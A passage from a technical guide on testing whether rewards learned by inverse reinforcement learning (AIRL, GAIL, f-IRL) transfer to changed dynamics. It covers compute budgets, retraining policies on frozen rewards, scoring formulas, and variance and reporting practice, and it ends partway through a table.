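| Re-optimize in the targets: 5 rewards × 3 targets | 15 | 15 million |
| Total | 80 | 170 million |

The team should set a minimum standard of imitation in advance, then draw five of the 20 settings at random for validation from those that meet it. Choosing the five best imitators would bring back the problem with source performance. If only three settings meet the standard, the team should validate those three and report that the other 17 failed.

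The four methods together need 320 runs and 680 million steps. Tuning the re-optimization algorithm with 20 settings, two seeds and two validation environments takes another 80 million steps, and training the oracle with five seeds in each target takes 15 million, for a total of 775 million. Policy transfer adds almost no computation because the GAIL runs already produce policies. But the GAIL setting that produces the best discriminator may not produce the best policy, so the team should choose a setting separately for each purpose. If the choices differ, five more source runs bring the total to 790 million steps.

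A team that can't run this many steps should cut the number of settings equally for all the methods. If each method gets five settings, and every setting that imitates well enough goes on to validation, learning the rewards for the search takes 30 million steps per method instead of 120 million. The total for the four methods falls from 680 million to 320 million. The smaller search may miss the best setting for any method, including the team's own, but it gives no method more chances than the others to win by luck.

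## Retraining a policy on the frozen reward

After tuning, the team has a trained reward network and needs to get a policy out of it. This step looks routine, but papers often leave out details of it that can change the result. The work goes in this order:

1. Choose one output of one saved network as the reward, and freeze it together with any scaling of its inputs.
2. Train a new policy on it in the unchanged source environment.
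3. Train another new policy on it in the target environment, with the same algorithm and settings.
4. Train an oracle in each environment for the same number of steps.
5. Save every policy at several points during training, and score all the saved versions by the ground-truth reward.

### What to freeze

If the reward network has a single output, the choice is trivial. AIRL is more complicated. Its discriminator combines a reward term g(s) and a second function h(s) into

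f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

and estimates the probability that a step came from the demonstrator as D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), where π(a|s) is the current policy's probability for the action. The policy trains on log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s). Someone could take any of these quantities for "the reward". The table gives their values in the source after perfect training, under the conditions that Fu and colleagues assume in their proof: deterministic dynamics, decomposability and a true reward that depends only on the state.

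| Output | Value in the source | As a frozen reward |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.5 everywhere | Gives a new policy nothing to optimize |
| f − log π, with the old policy's π | 0 everywhere | Gives nothing in the source, and a distorted signal in the target |
| f | The advantage | The reward term plus shaping |
| g | The true reward plus a constant | The intended choice |

The distortion in the second row arises because the frozen signal in the target equals γ times the difference between h at the state the agent reaches and h at the state the same action led to in the source. The agent gains only when an action leads to a better state than it did in the source, and gets nothing for ordinary progress towards the goal. If the code instead recomputes log π for the new policy, the term is only a bonus for randomness and doesn't cause this distortion.

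In theory, freezing f instead of g leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because the shaping uses the next state the agent actually reaches, provided the experimenters count h as zero wherever an episode ends. In practice, h approximates the value function of the source environment, so f gives immediate credit for every step along the demonstrator's route. This can help a new policy learn quickly in the source. In a maze with a moved wall, the same credit leads the policy to the wall first, and it may take a long time to find the way round. With a limited number of steps, f could therefore score better than g in the source and worse in the target.

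The team also has to decide which saved version of the network to freeze. Luo and colleagues used the final discriminator for each of their baselines, which is the obvious option but can be a poor choice, as explained below.

Many reward networks standardize their inputs with a running mean and standard deviation. These statistics are part of the reward function, so the reward is not frozen if they keep updating in the target environment. The same state then earns a different reward at the end of training than at the beginning.

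### How to train the new policy

The new policy should start from random weights. Starting from the source policy saves time but makes the score hard to interpret. After a few training steps, the score still mostly measures how well the source policy transfers. Even after long training, the policy may have stayed in states where the reward happens to be accurate, so the test would miss errors elsewhere.

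Algorithms such as SAC also keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps that they learn from repeatedly. During reward learning, Ni and colleagues carried the buffer and the policy's networks over from one round to the next, which saved a lot of computation and was safe because the dynamics stayed the same. Reusing the buffer in the target environment would be a mistake because it would train the policy on transitions that no longer occur.

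The scale of the reward affects the policy that SAC and similar algorithms learn, because they maximize reward plus α times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. The best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where Q is the expected return including future entropy bonuses. Multiplying the reward by 10 therefore has the same effect on the best policy as dividing α by 10.

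Suppose a policy must choose between two actions that both end the episode, and the learned reward for the right one is higher by 1. With α = 0.2, the policy picks the right action 99% of the time. If another method learns the same reward at a tenth of the scale, the policy picks the right action only 62% of the time. The second reward would appear much worse even though the two are equivalent.

Published entropy weights differ enough to matter. Fu and colleagues used 0.1 for the ant and 1.0 for the point mass. To put rewards on the same scale, experimenters can divide each one by its standard deviation over the same set of recorded steps. They can also use a version of SAC that automatically adjusts the entropy weight, α, to keep the policy's randomness at a set level.

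McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, rescaled their rewards to a standard deviation of one during reward learning, partly so that the same settings would work for all of them. They also shifted the mean to zero. The shift is safe on the Half Cheetah, where all episodes are the same length, but it changes how much a policy gains by surviving in environments where episodes can end early.

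The choice of algorithm can also affect the result, so Zhang and Zhou's practice of training on each frozen reward with both SAC and PPO is worth copying. Exact methods avoid this problem in a small environment with a known transition table.

### The unchanged environment as a control

A learned reward may be unable to train any new policy, even in the environment where it was learned. The second step of the procedure checks for this failure, so that nobody attributes it to the change in dynamics.

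Ni and colleagues ran this control for f-IRL and two competing methods. They learned each reward from a single demonstration, trained an SAC policy on it from scratch until it converged, and divided the policy's true return by the demonstrator's. In the table, "original" means the policy each method trained while learning the reward. The f-IRL figures are averages over three variants.

| Method | Policy | Hopper | Walker2d | Half Cheetah | Ant |
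|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL | Original | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| f-IRL | New | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| MaxEnt IRL | Original | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| MaxEnt IRL | New | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| AIRL | Original | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| AIRL | New | Not tested | Not tested | −0.03 | Not tested |

f-IRL and MaxEnt IRL pass. On the ant, their new policies even do better than the original ones, perhaps because the original policy trained for only ten episodes after each update of the reward, whereas the new one trained to convergence on a reward that no longer changed. These results also help to interpret f-IRL's weak score on the disabled ant, since a reward that reaches 0.82 on a healthy ant can evidently train a new policy.

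The rebuilt AIRL fails, since its new policy earned nothing on the Half Cheetah. If Ni and colleagues had tested this reward only under changed dynamics, the result would have looked like a failure to transfer.

The original AIRL experiments lack this control for the maze and the ant. Fu and colleagues report imitation scores for an intact ant, but those scores come from policies trained alongside the reward. Part of the gap between their state-only reward and the oracle on the disabled ant may be unrelated to the disabled legs. A few runs of retraining on the frozen reward with the intact ant would have shown how large that part is.

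The control needs its own oracle because the demonstrator may have trained for longer or with a different algorithm, so its return isn't a fair ceiling for a new policy trained for a fixed number of steps. In the previous section's example budget, retraining in the source on five rewards for each of the four methods adds 20 million steps, and five source oracles add another 5 million. That is about 3% of the total.

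Four outcomes are possible:

| Source | Target | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The reward works in this target |
| Succeeds | Fails | The change in dynamics exposed a fault in the reward, provided that the oracle succeeds |
| Fails | Fails | The reward can't train a new policy, and the test gives no information about the dynamics |
| Fails | Succeeds | The target is easier to learn, or the success was luck |

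Luo and colleagues got the second outcome on the Half Cheetah without their penalty on next-state information. The source run showed that the reward could be used to train a new policy, so the changed gravity is the natural explanation for the failure.

Successful retraining in the source environment doesn't rule out shaping in the learned reward. A reward that equals the advantage function may even be especially easy to learn from there, because it gives the policy feedback at every step on how much expected return each action loses.

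### Why a reward can fail a new policy

The original policy trains on a long series of rewards rather than on the final one alone, and each reward only needs to steer it from its current behaviour to something slightly better. If one version gives too much reward to some useless movement, the policy starts to make that movement, the method collects examples of it, and the next version corrects the mistake. A frozen reward can't be corrected this way. A new policy also starts out clumsy, and the network, like GAIL's final discriminator, may no longer score clumsy behaviour accurately.

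Fu and colleagues report this forgetting in AIRL and GAN-GCL too. To reduce it, they train the discriminator on the policy's behaviour from the previous 20 iterations as well as the current one. They claim only that this helps somewhat.

A window of the last 20 iterations covers only a limited part of training. For the ant, one policy update used 10,000 steps, so the window covers about 200,000 steps if each iteration makes one update. In a run of 500 iterations, that is 4% of the total, and the clumsy early behaviour drops out of the window long before the end. Keeping all past behaviour is the natural extension, but it had mixed results when Luo and colleagues tried it with GAIL.

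The reward's simplicity may have helped Fu and colleagues as much as the stored samples did. In their continuous tasks, AIRL's reward term was a linear function of its inputs, and only the shaping term was a neural network with hidden layers. A linear function can't fit the latest policy's behaviour closely while taking arbitrary values elsewhere. This explanation is a guess, because the paper doesn't compare linear and nonlinear reward terms.

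Luo and colleagues solve the problem by keeping old discriminators instead of old behaviour. They save one every five iterations in a run of 500 and average the rewards from the resulting 100 discriminators. They chose this because, on the Half Cheetah, early discriminators were better at recognizing poor behaviour and late ones were better on good behaviour.

An example with invented numbers shows how averaging can help. The reward is −log(1 − D), and the ensemble has only two members.

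| Discriminator | D for clumsy step | Reward | D for skilled step | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.61 |
| Final | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Average of the two rewards | | 0.46 | | 2.65 |

The final discriminator gives more reward to the clumsy step, so a new policy trained on it alone would learn the wrong behavior. The average ranks the steps correctly because the early discriminator's rewards vary much more than the final one's. That could become a drawback later in training, when the policy needs the final discriminator's finer distinctions. Luo and colleagues didn't try weighting the members differently. In their method, larger ensembles generally worked better.

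An ensemble of old discriminators doesn't protect against changed dynamics. The Half Cheetah failed to learn under changed gravity with the ensemble in use and only the penalty missing. Forgetting is a separate fault from dependence on the source dynamics, so a method that fixes forgetting can still depend on those dynamics.

### When more training makes the reward worse

McKinney and colleagues measured how training the original policy for longer affects new policies. They learned rewards from preferences instead of demonstrations. A labeler picks the better of two short pieces of behaviour, and a network learns a reward that predicts these choices. The current policy trains on that reward and supplies new behaviour to compare. The labels in the experiment were synthetic. The piece with the higher true reward was usually marked as better, with more errors when the two rewards were close.

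On the Half Cheetah, each reward-learning run used 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments, spread over 50 rounds. McKinney and colleagues varied only the original policy's total training steps, from 1 million to 8 million, or roughly 20,000 to 160,000 per round. At each setting they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each, for 50 retraining runs. This design can separate bad luck in learning a reward from bad luck in training on it.

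More training raised the original policy's return but lowered the new policies' returns. Anyone who judged the rewards by the original policy would have ranked the settings in the wrong order, even though the dynamics had not changed.

McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that the training data explain this result. With 8 million steps, the policy becomes good early, so the comparisons are overwhelmingly between good segments. With 1 million steps, they cover poor, middling and good behaviour more evenly. A network trained mostly on good behaviour may give little useful guidance to a policy that starts at random. McKinney and colleagues didn't test this hypothesis by rebalancing the data.

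The hypothesis also fits the better rewards that Zhang and Zhou got from PPO-AIRL, which learned more slowly than SAC-AIRL and trained for more steps. Training for many steps therefore isn't harmful in itself, and how much mediocre behaviour the reward network is trained on may matter more.

In a simple 10 × 10 grid, McKinney and colleagues found no such decline. New policies did slightly better than the original ones, and longer training did not significantly harm them. But after 400,000 steps the learned rewards moved further from the true reward, measured by a distance that ignores shaping and scale, and the new policies' returns did not reflect this.

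A third experiment shows a failure that no optimizer could have avoided. The environment is a 20 × 20 grid divided by a wall with a narrow gap, and the agent earns reward by staying in the inner half. Because the original policy stays there, the data contain little about the outer half, and the reward network sometimes assigns outer states high values that the data don't support. The experimenters computed the new policies directly from each learned reward, so slow learning couldn't have affected the result. Some of these policies did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

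Averaging five reward networks, each trained on a different random resample of the data, removed the failures. Every new policy then did at least as well as its original across 20 seeds, although the ensemble barely changed how well the originals performed. The five networks rarely have false peaks in the same place, so averaging lowers them. This suggests that an ensemble is worth trying in a transfer test, where a change in dynamics may send the agent into states that the source data hardly covered. However, the evidence comes from one small environment, and McKinney and colleagues warn that the design choices that helped there may not help at a larger scale.

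### Repaired rewards and longer training

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), a later study, had better results. It starts from a human-written reward that leads to bad behaviour when an algorithm optimizes it. The method trains a policy on this reward and asks for preferences between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's. It then learns a correction to add to the reward, which mostly lowers the reward where it was too high, and repeats the process.

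They cite McKinney and colleagues as the reason for retraining. They used PPO to train new policies on the repaired rewards, with three seeds for each of three simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars on a motorway, setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. The new policies were close to optimal in all three. Starting from a mostly sensible written reward may explain part of the difference from the earlier study, because the reward then has reasonable values even where the preferences give no information. The tasks and the algorithm also differed, so we can't determine the cause by comparing the two studies.

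Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then continued training well beyond the number of steps used during the repair. Results stayed the same or improved in the traffic task and improved in the pandemic task, but eventually got worse in the insulin task. The original written reward in the insulin task put too much weight on the cost of treatment, and a policy trained on it sacrificed the patient's health. The repair evidently worked for policies trained up to a certain point, but not for every policy that further training could produce.

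They advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible in an unchanged environment, where that number is known to have worked, but it is harder to apply in a transfer test. A robot with two disabled legs may need several times as many steps to learn to walk as an undamaged one, so the same number of steps doesn't mean the same degree of optimization. If a reward works only up to a certain number of training steps, any claim that it transfers has to include that number.

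### Too few steps and too many

If the re-optimization budget is too small, a good reward that is slow to learn from looks like a bad one. Longer training may lead the policy to behaviour that earns a high learned reward but a low true one, and experimenters will miss this if they stop training where the true return is highest.

In an invented example, a team retrains a policy for a damaged walking robot on each of two frozen rewards. Reward A includes shaping that speeds up learning, but it also over-rewards a lunging movement that never occurred in the source environment. Reward B is nearly right, but it barely distinguishes between bad gaits, so learning starts slowly. The numbers in the next two tables are also invented.

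| True return | 0.5 million steps | 2 million steps | 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 900 | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| Reward A | 1,100 | 2,300 | 900 |
| Reward B | 200 | 1,200 | 2,700 |

At half a million steps, A beats the oracle. This can happen with real rewards. Luo and colleagues report that policies learned faster from their reward than from the true one. At 2 million steps, A has 96% of the oracle's return and B has 50%, so a researcher who stopped there would recommend A. By 10 million steps, A has fallen to 30% and B has risen to 90%.

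Picking the best point on each curve would hide most of the difference between A and B. A would get 2,300 and B 2,700, or 77% and 90% of the oracle's final return, and the results would not show A's collapse. Picking that point also requires the true reward, whereas stopping training when the *learned* return levels off does not.

The learned return also helps explain a low score. The next table gives each new policy's return under the reward it was trained on. The last column gives the return of the oracle's final policy under the same learned reward, which the team can calculate by replaying that policy in the target.

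| Learned return | 0.5 million steps | 2 million steps | 10 million steps | Oracle's final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 750 |
| Reward B | 150 | 480 | 960 | 980 |

At 2 million steps, B's policy has a learned return of 480, while the oracle's policy would get 980 under the same learned reward. Because the algorithm hasn't yet found a policy that scores this well, B's low true return at this point is not evidence against the reward. Even at 10 million steps, the algorithm may account for some of the remaining gap between B and the oracle.

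A's final policy, by contrast, gets more learned return than the oracle's policy (1,000 against 750) but much less true return (900 against 3,000). The learned reward ranks these two policies in the wrong order, and a better algorithm could not change that. This matches a definition of reward hacking that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use, in which two rewards are "hackable" if switching from one policy to another raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. At 2 million steps, A's policy still had less learned return than the oracle's, so it earned its good true return when the algorithm had only partly optimized the learned reward.

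If the algorithm maximized reward plus an entropy bonus, both learned returns in the comparison should include the bonus. If the learned and true returns both fall, the likely cause is unstable training, since a policy that exploits an error in the reward gets a higher learned return.

A team can set its training budgets by first training the oracle in the target. The shortest budget should be roughly where the oracle's return levels off. The longest should be several times that, or more if the learned return for any reward is still climbing. The team should fix the budgets and choose which one its main claim will rest on before it trains on any learned reward. If it later extends the budgets for one reward, it should extend them for all. Reporting several budgets takes no more training than running the longest one, because policies saved during that run supply the earlier scores. This doesn't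 work for an algorithm whose learning rate shrinks over the planned length of training, because a policy saved halfway through differs from one that finished a run half as long.

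## Scoring and reporting ground-truth returns

After retraining, the experimenters have a set of policies and the ground-truth return of each one. They then use these returns to judge the learned reward, and their conclusion can depend on the formula they choose. On the disabled ant, for example, Fu and colleagues' best learned reward achieves 41% or 51% of what was possible, depending on the formula.

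### Six scores

Let J be the ground-truth return of a policy trained on the learned reward, averaged over test episodes in the target environment. Let O be the same average for the oracle. Let F be a floor, the return of a policy that counts as no achievement, such as a copied policy or one that keeps the robot motionless.

| Score | Formula | Perfect value |
|---|---|---|
| Raw return | J | Depends on the task |
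| Ratio to the oracle | J / O | 1 |
| Rescaled return | (J − F) / (O − F) | 1 |
| Success rate | Successful episodes / all episodes | 1 |
| Suboptimality | O − J, as an estimate of V* − V^π | 0 |
| Worst case | Largest suboptimality over several target environments | 0 |

The next table gives four of these scores for the state-only reward that Fu and colleagues learned with AIRL. The floor is the return from policy transfer, which was −29.9 in the maze and −58.8 on the ant.

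| Score | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Raw return | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Ratio to the oracle | 1.04 | 0.41 |
| Rescaled return | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Suboptimality | 0.37 | 185.2 |

The raw return means nothing without the others, since −8.82 is an excellent result and 130.3 a mediocre one.

The ratio to the oracle works only if a policy that achieves nothing has a return of zero. All returns in the maze are negative, so better policies have smaller ratios. AIRL's ratio of 1.04 means that it did slightly worse than the oracle, and the copied policy did worse still, with a ratio of 3.54. The ratio can also mislead when returns are positive. If the ant received an extra point for each of 1,000 steps, the optimal policy would stay the same, but both returns would rise by 1,000 and the ratio would go from 41% to 86%. In their target experiments, Hao and colleagues avoid negative returns by adding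 a constant that makes every reward non-negative, but any ratio computed afterwards depends on that constant.

Ni and colleagues report returns divided by the demonstrator's return and, in their main imitation results, replace negative ratios with zero. A robot that stays still and one that runs backwards at full speed could then both score 0.00.

Rescaling solves the problem of constants if all episodes have the same length, but it makes the score depend on the floor. The ant's 41% uses a floor of zero. Using policy transfer as the floor gives 51%, and the −29.9 that Ni and colleagues list for policy transfer, apparently by mistake, would give 46%. A copied policy is a sensible floor for a transfer test because the score is then the share of the possible improvement over copying that the method achieves. However, all methods need the same floor, and it has to be well below the oracle. If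 the copied policy scores 95 and the oracle 100, a one-point change in J moves the rescaled return by 20 percentage points.

The floor also affects whether a result counts as "near-optimal", as Fu and colleagues describe theirs. In the maze, a floor of −10 would lower the score from 98% to 76%. On the ant, the score is far from optimal with either floor. Experimenters who use the term should define it in advance in terms of the task, for example as covering 90% of the oracle's distance.

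### When the oracle is too weak

An undertrained oracle raises the ratio and the rescaled return and lowers the suboptimality. The effect can be large, as Gui and Doshi's Half Cheetah results show. In an earlier version of their paper, TraIRL scores 4,746 points on the healthy robot and the expert scores 7,590, a ratio of 63%. In the later version, TraIRL scores 5,835 and the expert 6,420, a ratio of 91%. Part of the improvement comes from the weaker expert, because 5,835 is only 77% of the earlier expert's score.

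Even 7,590 may be far from the best possible return. Ni and colleagues trained demonstrators on the Half Cheetah with SAC, which Gui and Doshi also used, and got a return of 12,427. If both groups used the same reward and episode length, TraIRL's 5,835 is 47% of the return that Ni and colleagues got with SAC.

A score above 100% warns that the reference policy may be suboptimal or that the difference may be noise. In Fu and colleagues' imitation tests on the Half Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,839.8 and the expert 1,811.2, so one of these must be true. With a known transition table, experimenters can avoid a suboptimal reference by computing the oracle's policy instead of training it, as Hao and colleagues do. In a simulator, they can report two ceilings: the return of an oracle trained with the same optimizer and budget as the policies for the learned rewards, and the best return anyone has achieved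 in that exact environment.

### Success rates and worst cases

A success rate can be calculated without an oracle, and it suits the maze, where the agent either reaches the goal or doesn't. It doesn't measure how long the agent took. For a walking robot, the evaluator has to choose a distance that counts as success, and a convenient choice can make a poor policy look good.

A success rate estimated from a few runs is also imprecise. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions, and reports a 95% interval of 92.9% to 100% when all 50 training runs succeed. The same formula gives 57% to 100% when there are only five runs and all succeed.

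Suboptimality is measured in the units of the reward, so the maze's 0.37 and the ant's 185.2 are not comparable. The worst-case score of Villin and colleagues is a maximum over targets, so the target with the largest returns will tend to dominate it. Dividing each suboptimality by that target's O − F helps. Noise also inflates the maximum, just as it inflates the best of many tuning trials. If a reward loses exactly 100 points in each of ten targets and each estimate has a standard error of 20, the largest estimate will average about 131. Retraining with new seeds is again the remedy.

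### Why ant scores from different papers cannot be pooled

Many papers test on "the ant", but collecting their scores in one table doesn't work, as the returns of policies trained on the true reward show. *oIRL* (2020), which extends AIRL to actions that last several steps, adds two more variants, a "Big Ant" and an "Amputated Ant" with one shortened leg.

| Work | Ant | Optimizer | Return on the true reward |
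|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Intact | TRPO | 1,537.9 |
| Ni and colleagues | Intact | SAC | 5,926.2 |
| Fu and colleagues | Two legs disabled and shrunk | TRPO | 315.5 |
| *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Two legs disabled and shrunk | SAC | 1,089 |
| *oIRL* | One leg shortened | PPO | 335.4 |
| *oIRL* | Big Ant | PPO | 142.9 |
| Gui and Doshi | Legs 1 and 3 disabled | SAC | 3,369.1 |

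The injury can't be the whole explanation, because the returns for the two intact ants differ by a factor of almost four. Similar returns don't mean that the tasks are similar, either. The Amputated Ant's return of 335.4 is close to Fu and colleagues' 315.5, but the injury and the optimizer are different.

The reward terms and episode length probably explain much of the difference. MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.ant*, which follows the common version of the task, gives a bonus of 1 for each step the robot stays healthy and limits episodes to 1,000 steps. A robot that stands still can therefore earn 1,000 points, three times what Fu and colleagues' oracle earned. Their paper doesn't give the episode length, but their ant very likely had a smaller bonus, shorter episodes, or episodes that ended early. A return of 2,918 on Gui and Doshi's ant and one of 130.3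 on Fu and colleagues' ant may be made up of different rewards.

The optimizer is the other likely cause, as the gap between TRPO and SAC on the disabled ant suggests.

The simulator version matters too, but probably less. According to the documentation of Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, contact forces may always be zero in Ant-v3 and earlier if the interface to the simulator is newer than version 2.0. In Ant-v4, the robot's observations leave out contact forces by default, according to the documentation of Gymnasium's predecessor, Gym. The penalty on these forces is small, at most about 40 points in 1,000 steps with MushroomRL's weight of 0.0005 and about 80 force readings limited to between −1 and 1. The observations could have a larger effect, since training with contact forces can give worse results, according to Gym's documentation.

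The only safe way to compare two papers' methods is to run both in the same code. Rescaling each paper's scores isn't enough, because the papers still use different score floors, optimizers and injuries to the simulated agent.

### Breaking the return into its terms

The standard ant's reward per step is

healthy bonus + forward speed − control cost − contact cost

Gym computes forward speed as the distance covered in a step divided by the step's duration, which is 0.05 seconds by default. The speed term therefore adds up to 20 times the distance in metres over an episode. The table shows how four invented policies and a robot that never moves could earn their returns, excluding the contact cost.

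| Policy | Distance | Forward | Healthy bonus | Control cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 120 m | 2,400 | 1,000 | −400 | 3,000 |
| Wasteful walker | 75 m | 1,500 | 1,000 | −1,000 | 1,500 |
| Walker that falls halfway | 60 m | 1,200 | 500 | −200 | 1,500 |
| Slow shuffler | 27.5 m | 550 | 1,000 | −50 | 1,500 |
| Motionless robot | 0 m | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Three of the policies earn half the oracle's return, for different reasons. The one that falls moves as fast as the oracle and uses as little effort until it falls, so its learned reward probably gives too little weight to balance. The wasteful walker's learned reward may lack only the control cost. The shuffler has hardly learned the task. If the motionless robot's return is scored as 0%, all three policies score 25% instead of 50%, which is more accurate but still doesn't distinguish them.

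This affects how to read published scores. In the earlier version of Gui and Doshi's paper, AIRL scores 947 on the target ant, or 28% of the expert's return. If the experiment used the standard bonus and episode length, a robot that stood still would have scored more. If standing still counted as 0%, f-IRL's 1,598 would fall from 47% to 25%, and TraIRL's 2,918 from 87% to 81%. The ranking would stay the same, but AIRL would no longer appear partly successful.

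The simulator already computes each reward term, so logging the terms separately requires no extra computation. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Ant*, for example, returns the ant's forward speed, sideways speed and control cost as separate numbers. For robots with disabled legs, experimenters should also log the control costs of working and disabled motors separately. Fu and colleagues report only totals, so we can't tell whether their ant lost its 185.2 points because it moved too slowly or because its control cost was too high.

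### Two levels of randomness

Running a reward-learning algorithm twice gives two different rewards, and training twice on the same frozen reward gives two different policies. These are separate sources of variation. If σ_R is the standard deviation between learned rewards and σ_T the standard deviation between retrainings on one reward, then the average over n rewards with m retrainings each has a variance of

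σ_R²/n + σ_T²/(nm)

More retrainings shrink only the part that contains σ_T. More learned rewards shrink both.

Suppose a method produces these rescaled returns, in percent:

| Learned reward | Five retrainings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82, 85, 79, 84, 80 | 82 |
| 2 | 31, 27, 35, 29, 33 | 31 |
| 3 | 76, 73, 78, 71, 77 | 75 |
| 4 | 12, 15, 9, 14, 10 | 12 |
| 5 | 68, 72, 66, 70, 74 | 70 |

A team that learned only reward 1 and retrained on it five times would report an average of 82 with a 95% interval of about 79 to 85. The interval is correct for reward 1, but the method's average over all five rewards is 54. Because the team learned only one reward, it can't know that the next run of the method may produce reward 4.

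Treating all 25 scores as independent gives an interval of 42 to 66, which is also much too narrow. The correct method is to average the scores across each reward's retrainings and compute the interval from the five averages, which gives 16 to 92. Using only the first retraining of each reward gives almost the same interval, so the other 20 runs added very little.

If learning a reward takes c_R steps and retraining takes c_T, the most efficient number of retrainings per reward is √(c_R σ_T² / (c_T σ_R²)). When learning a reward takes three times as many steps as retraining, and results vary as much between rewards as between retrainings on the same reward, this is about 1.7, so two retrainings per reward are usually a good choice.

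Published tests often don't make clear whether the researchers repeated the reward learning, the retraining or only the evaluation episodes. Fu and colleagues report five runs but don't say whether they learned five rewards or retrained five times on one. Gui and Doshi report a significant difference between TraIRL and I2L (p < 0.01) in the earlier version of their paper, but they don't give the number of reward-learning runs in the main text, so the test may only compare episodes of two particular policies.

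All the rewards may also come from one set of demonstrations. In that case, the interval doesn't cover what would happen with another demonstrator.

### Intervals and sample sizes

The intervals above use the t-distribution, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends for a simple calculation. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) instead multiplies the standard error by 1.96, which is fine for large samples. With five rewards the correct multiplier is 2.78, and using 1.96 would wrongly narrow the example's interval from 16 to 92 down to 27 to 81. The microrobot paper also notes that a standard deviation describes how much runs differ, while a confidence interval describes the uncertainty in their mean. Any "±" in a table therefore needs a label saying which of the two it is.

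*Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that scores are often skewed and that the bootstrap is often more robust. For a transfer test, it works as follows:

1. Draw n learned rewards at random from the n available, with replacement.
2. For each reward drawn, take its average over retrainings. If a reward was tested in several target environments, keep its scores from all of them together, because a bad reward may fail in all of them.
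3. Draw the oracle's and the copied policy's runs in the same way, since O and F are estimates too.
4. Compute the rescaled return from the averages.
5. Repeat thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The bootstrap can't make up for a small sample. Bootstrapping the five averages in the example, with O and F fixed, gives an interval of 28 to 77, which is too narrow.

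Most of this advice goes back to Agarwal and colleagues' 2021 work on Atari games. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), they found that comparing averages of five runs per game made a useless change look beneficial about half the time. This is expected, because one of two equally good methods will always have the higher average. Several well-known improvements vanished or reversed once Agarwal and colleagues accounted for the uncertainty.

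Agarwal and colleagues also proposed the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of the runs before averaging. It is less sensitive to outliers than the mean, but in a transfer test the outliers may be the main result. If six of eight learned rewards score 90 and two score 0, the mean is 67.5 and the interquartile mean is 90. Experimenters who use it should also report how many rewards failed.

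*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, shows how slowly uncertainty shrinks as seeds are added. It used 20 seeds in each of eight environments, and the half-width of the 95% interval fell from about 90% of the mean at two seeds to 40% at three and 22% at five. In two environments, the interval was narrower at three seeds than at 20 because the first runs happened to agree, so a narrow interval from three runs is weak evidence that a method is stable.

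*What Broke & Why* (2026), which is about training language models, gives a formula for how many seeds a comparison needs. At the usual settings (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number per method is about 15.7 × (σ/Δ)², where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. The averages in the example have a standard deviation of about 31 points, so detecting a difference of 30 points would take about 17 learned rewards per method, and a difference of 10 points about 150. Few teams have the resources to train that many, so most transfer tests can detect only large differences.

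Pairing runs can reduce the number needed. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* starts run i of every variant from the same random state and analyses the differences between matching runs. In a transfer test, the natural pairs are rewards that different methods learned from the same demonstrations, because an unusually uninformative set will hurt all the methods. The paper also averages each run's last few checkpoints. For its deep Q-learning variants, the return of a typical run varied by 5 to 21 points (one standard deviation) over the last 20 checkpoints, so a score from the final checkpoint alone depends partly on chance.

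### What to include in a report

- **Environment:** library and version, reward formula with all weights, episode length, conditions that end an episode, and the exact change between source and target.
- **Training:** optimizer, settings and number of steps for the learned rewards and for the oracle.
- **Raw returns:** learned reward, oracle, copied policy and random policy, in the unchanged source and in every target.
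- **Rescaled returns:** the policy used as the floor, with no clipping of scores below 0 or above 1.
- **Terms of the return:** speed or distance, effort and survival, plus a success rate if the task has a clear goal.
- **Counts:** demonstration sets, learned rewards, retrainings per reward and test episodes per policy, as four separate numbers.
- **Uncertainty:** intervals based on variation between learned rewards, and every individual score in an appendix.
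- **Failures:** the number of learned rewards that failed, and the worst result over the targets.
- **Evaluation:** which checkpoints count, and whether the policy picks actions at random, as in Ni and colleagues' imitation results, or always takes the most likely one.

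## Telling a recovered reward from one that works by chance

Return in the target environment doesn't reliably show whether a learned reward is right, because a policy trained on a wrong reward can still get a high return, and failure to optimize the right reward can lead to a low one.

A good score is stronger evidence that a reward was recovered when wrong rewards rarely get the same score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in five learned rewards is a recovered one, and that 90% of recovered rewards and 60% of wrong ones pass a test. Out of 100 learned rewards, 18 recovered and 48 wrong ones pass, so a passing reward has only a 27% chance of being a recovered one. If only 5% of wrong rewards passed, the chance would be 82%. Experimenters can estimate the pass rate of wrong rewards by building some and seeing how many pass.

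### Rival explanations and the checks that separate them

| Target return | Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| High | The reward was recovered | It also passes in targets that expose different errors, and is close to the true reward |
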